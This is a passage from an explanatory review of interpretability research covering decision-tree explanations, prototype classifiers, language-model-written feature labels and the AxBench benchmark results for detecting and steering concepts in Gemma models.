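People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a model they have read correctly. Suppose a lender uses a decision tree that approves anyone with a steady income or savings, and the tree checks income first. An applicant with savings but no steady income follows the path "no steady income, savings, approve." Someone reading that path might think the lack of income contributed to the approval, although savings alone were enough.

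This tree has only one unnecessary condition, but *No silver bullet* argues that explanations people read off interpretable models can contain any number of them. It proposes having a program remove the unnecessary conditions, which is fast for decision trees and lists. For dense networks, the same task requires the much harder proofs described earlier.

The explanations for some image classifiers are learned examples of image parts, such as a particular kind of beak. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* tested whether people could use these explanations to predict a classifier's decisions. Across 607 sets of explanations, people were right 85% to 96% of the time for four of the methods, but only 49% for a fifth, ProtoPool. In ProtoPool, the same example can belong to several classes, so recognising a beak isn't enough to predict which bird the classifier will choose.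 The percentages can be used to compare the methods, but they don't measure how much the explanations helped, because people might have predicted many of the decisions from the images alone.

Even a correct explanation can make decisions worse if people trust it too much. Lage and colleagues describe a study of software that advises doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short or missing explanations prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. This is a reason to measure how well people make decisions using an explanation, as well as whether they find it convincing.

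### Labels written by language models

For large language models, people can't read all the parts even if each one is simple. Labelling 34 million features at one a minute would take one person about 65 years without a break. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels and to check them:

1. A language model reads passages in which a feature or neuron is strongly active and writes a short label.
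2. A language model that sees only the label and some other text predicts the activation at each word.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A label can score well and still miss half of what a neuron does. Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "the red bus Tuesday left" are 0, 8, 0, 6 and 0, and the label "colour words" leads to predictions of 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predictions and the activations is 0.75, although the label doesn't cover days of the week.

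A team at OpenAI used this method in 2023 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Most labels scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons had one that scored 0.8 or higher. Labels for SAE features now often do much better on an easier test, which only requires predicting whether a feature is active. But the experiments with random controls showed that features from untrained networks and partly random SAEs can get similar scores.

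One way to test a label is to check whether it fits texts that activate the feature. A harder test is to write new texts that fit the label and check whether they activate the feature. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) applied this harder test to 500 labels from public SAEs, as part of a wider comparison with simpler methods.

### Finding and controlling concepts

AxBench tests two uses of a concept's direction in a model's activations. Detection uses the direction to recognise whether a text contains the concept. Steering adds the direction to the activations so that the model writes about the concept. Wu and colleagues tested both at two layers in each of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

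For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it, and Gemma's ordinary answers served as texts that didn't. The methods that needed training used 144 examples. The detection test also included misleading texts that used related words in a different sense.

In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it toward the concept. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Points of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero for any of the three gives zero overall, so a method can't succeed by making the model repeat the concept endlessly. Wu and colleagues used half the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and the other half to test it.

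The simplest method, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, trained to tell the two kinds of text apart. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. The table gives averages over the four layers. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

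| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | n/a | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | n/a |

The two SAE rows suggest that much of the detection problem comes from the labels. The SAEs usually had a feature that detected the concept well, but it often wasn't the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Better labels might not fix steering, though, because the features that were best at detection steered slightly worse than those chosen by label. The linear probe was even more uneven, with nearly the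 best detection score and the worst steering score in the table.

A method could get a detection score above 0.9 without finding anything about how Gemma represents a concept. Counting words, which ignores the model's activations, did almost as well as the best SAE features. Wu and colleagues note that word counts can exploit patterns in text written by a language model.

Steering is the more demanding test, and simply prompting the model to include the concept worked best on it. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 did no better on the larger model than on the smaller one.

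Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes that used SAE features. The team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They selected and labelled features with a supervised method, which uses examples of known concepts, and report that SAEs then came close to LoRA fine-tuning on the benchmark. They also found that features chosen only for how well their labels fit were surprisingly good at producing the labelled concept. These results support the view that poor labelling and selection had limited SAEs' performance. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison, so SAEs that matched LoRA would still perform worse than prompting, the simplest baseline.

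An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas supervised methods such as difference in means and linear probes need someone to name the concept and supply examples. AxBench can't measure this advantage because Wu and colleagues fixed the list of concepts in advance. A fairer test would be to give two teams a model with an unknown fault, let only one use an SAE, and compare how often and how quickly each finds the fault.
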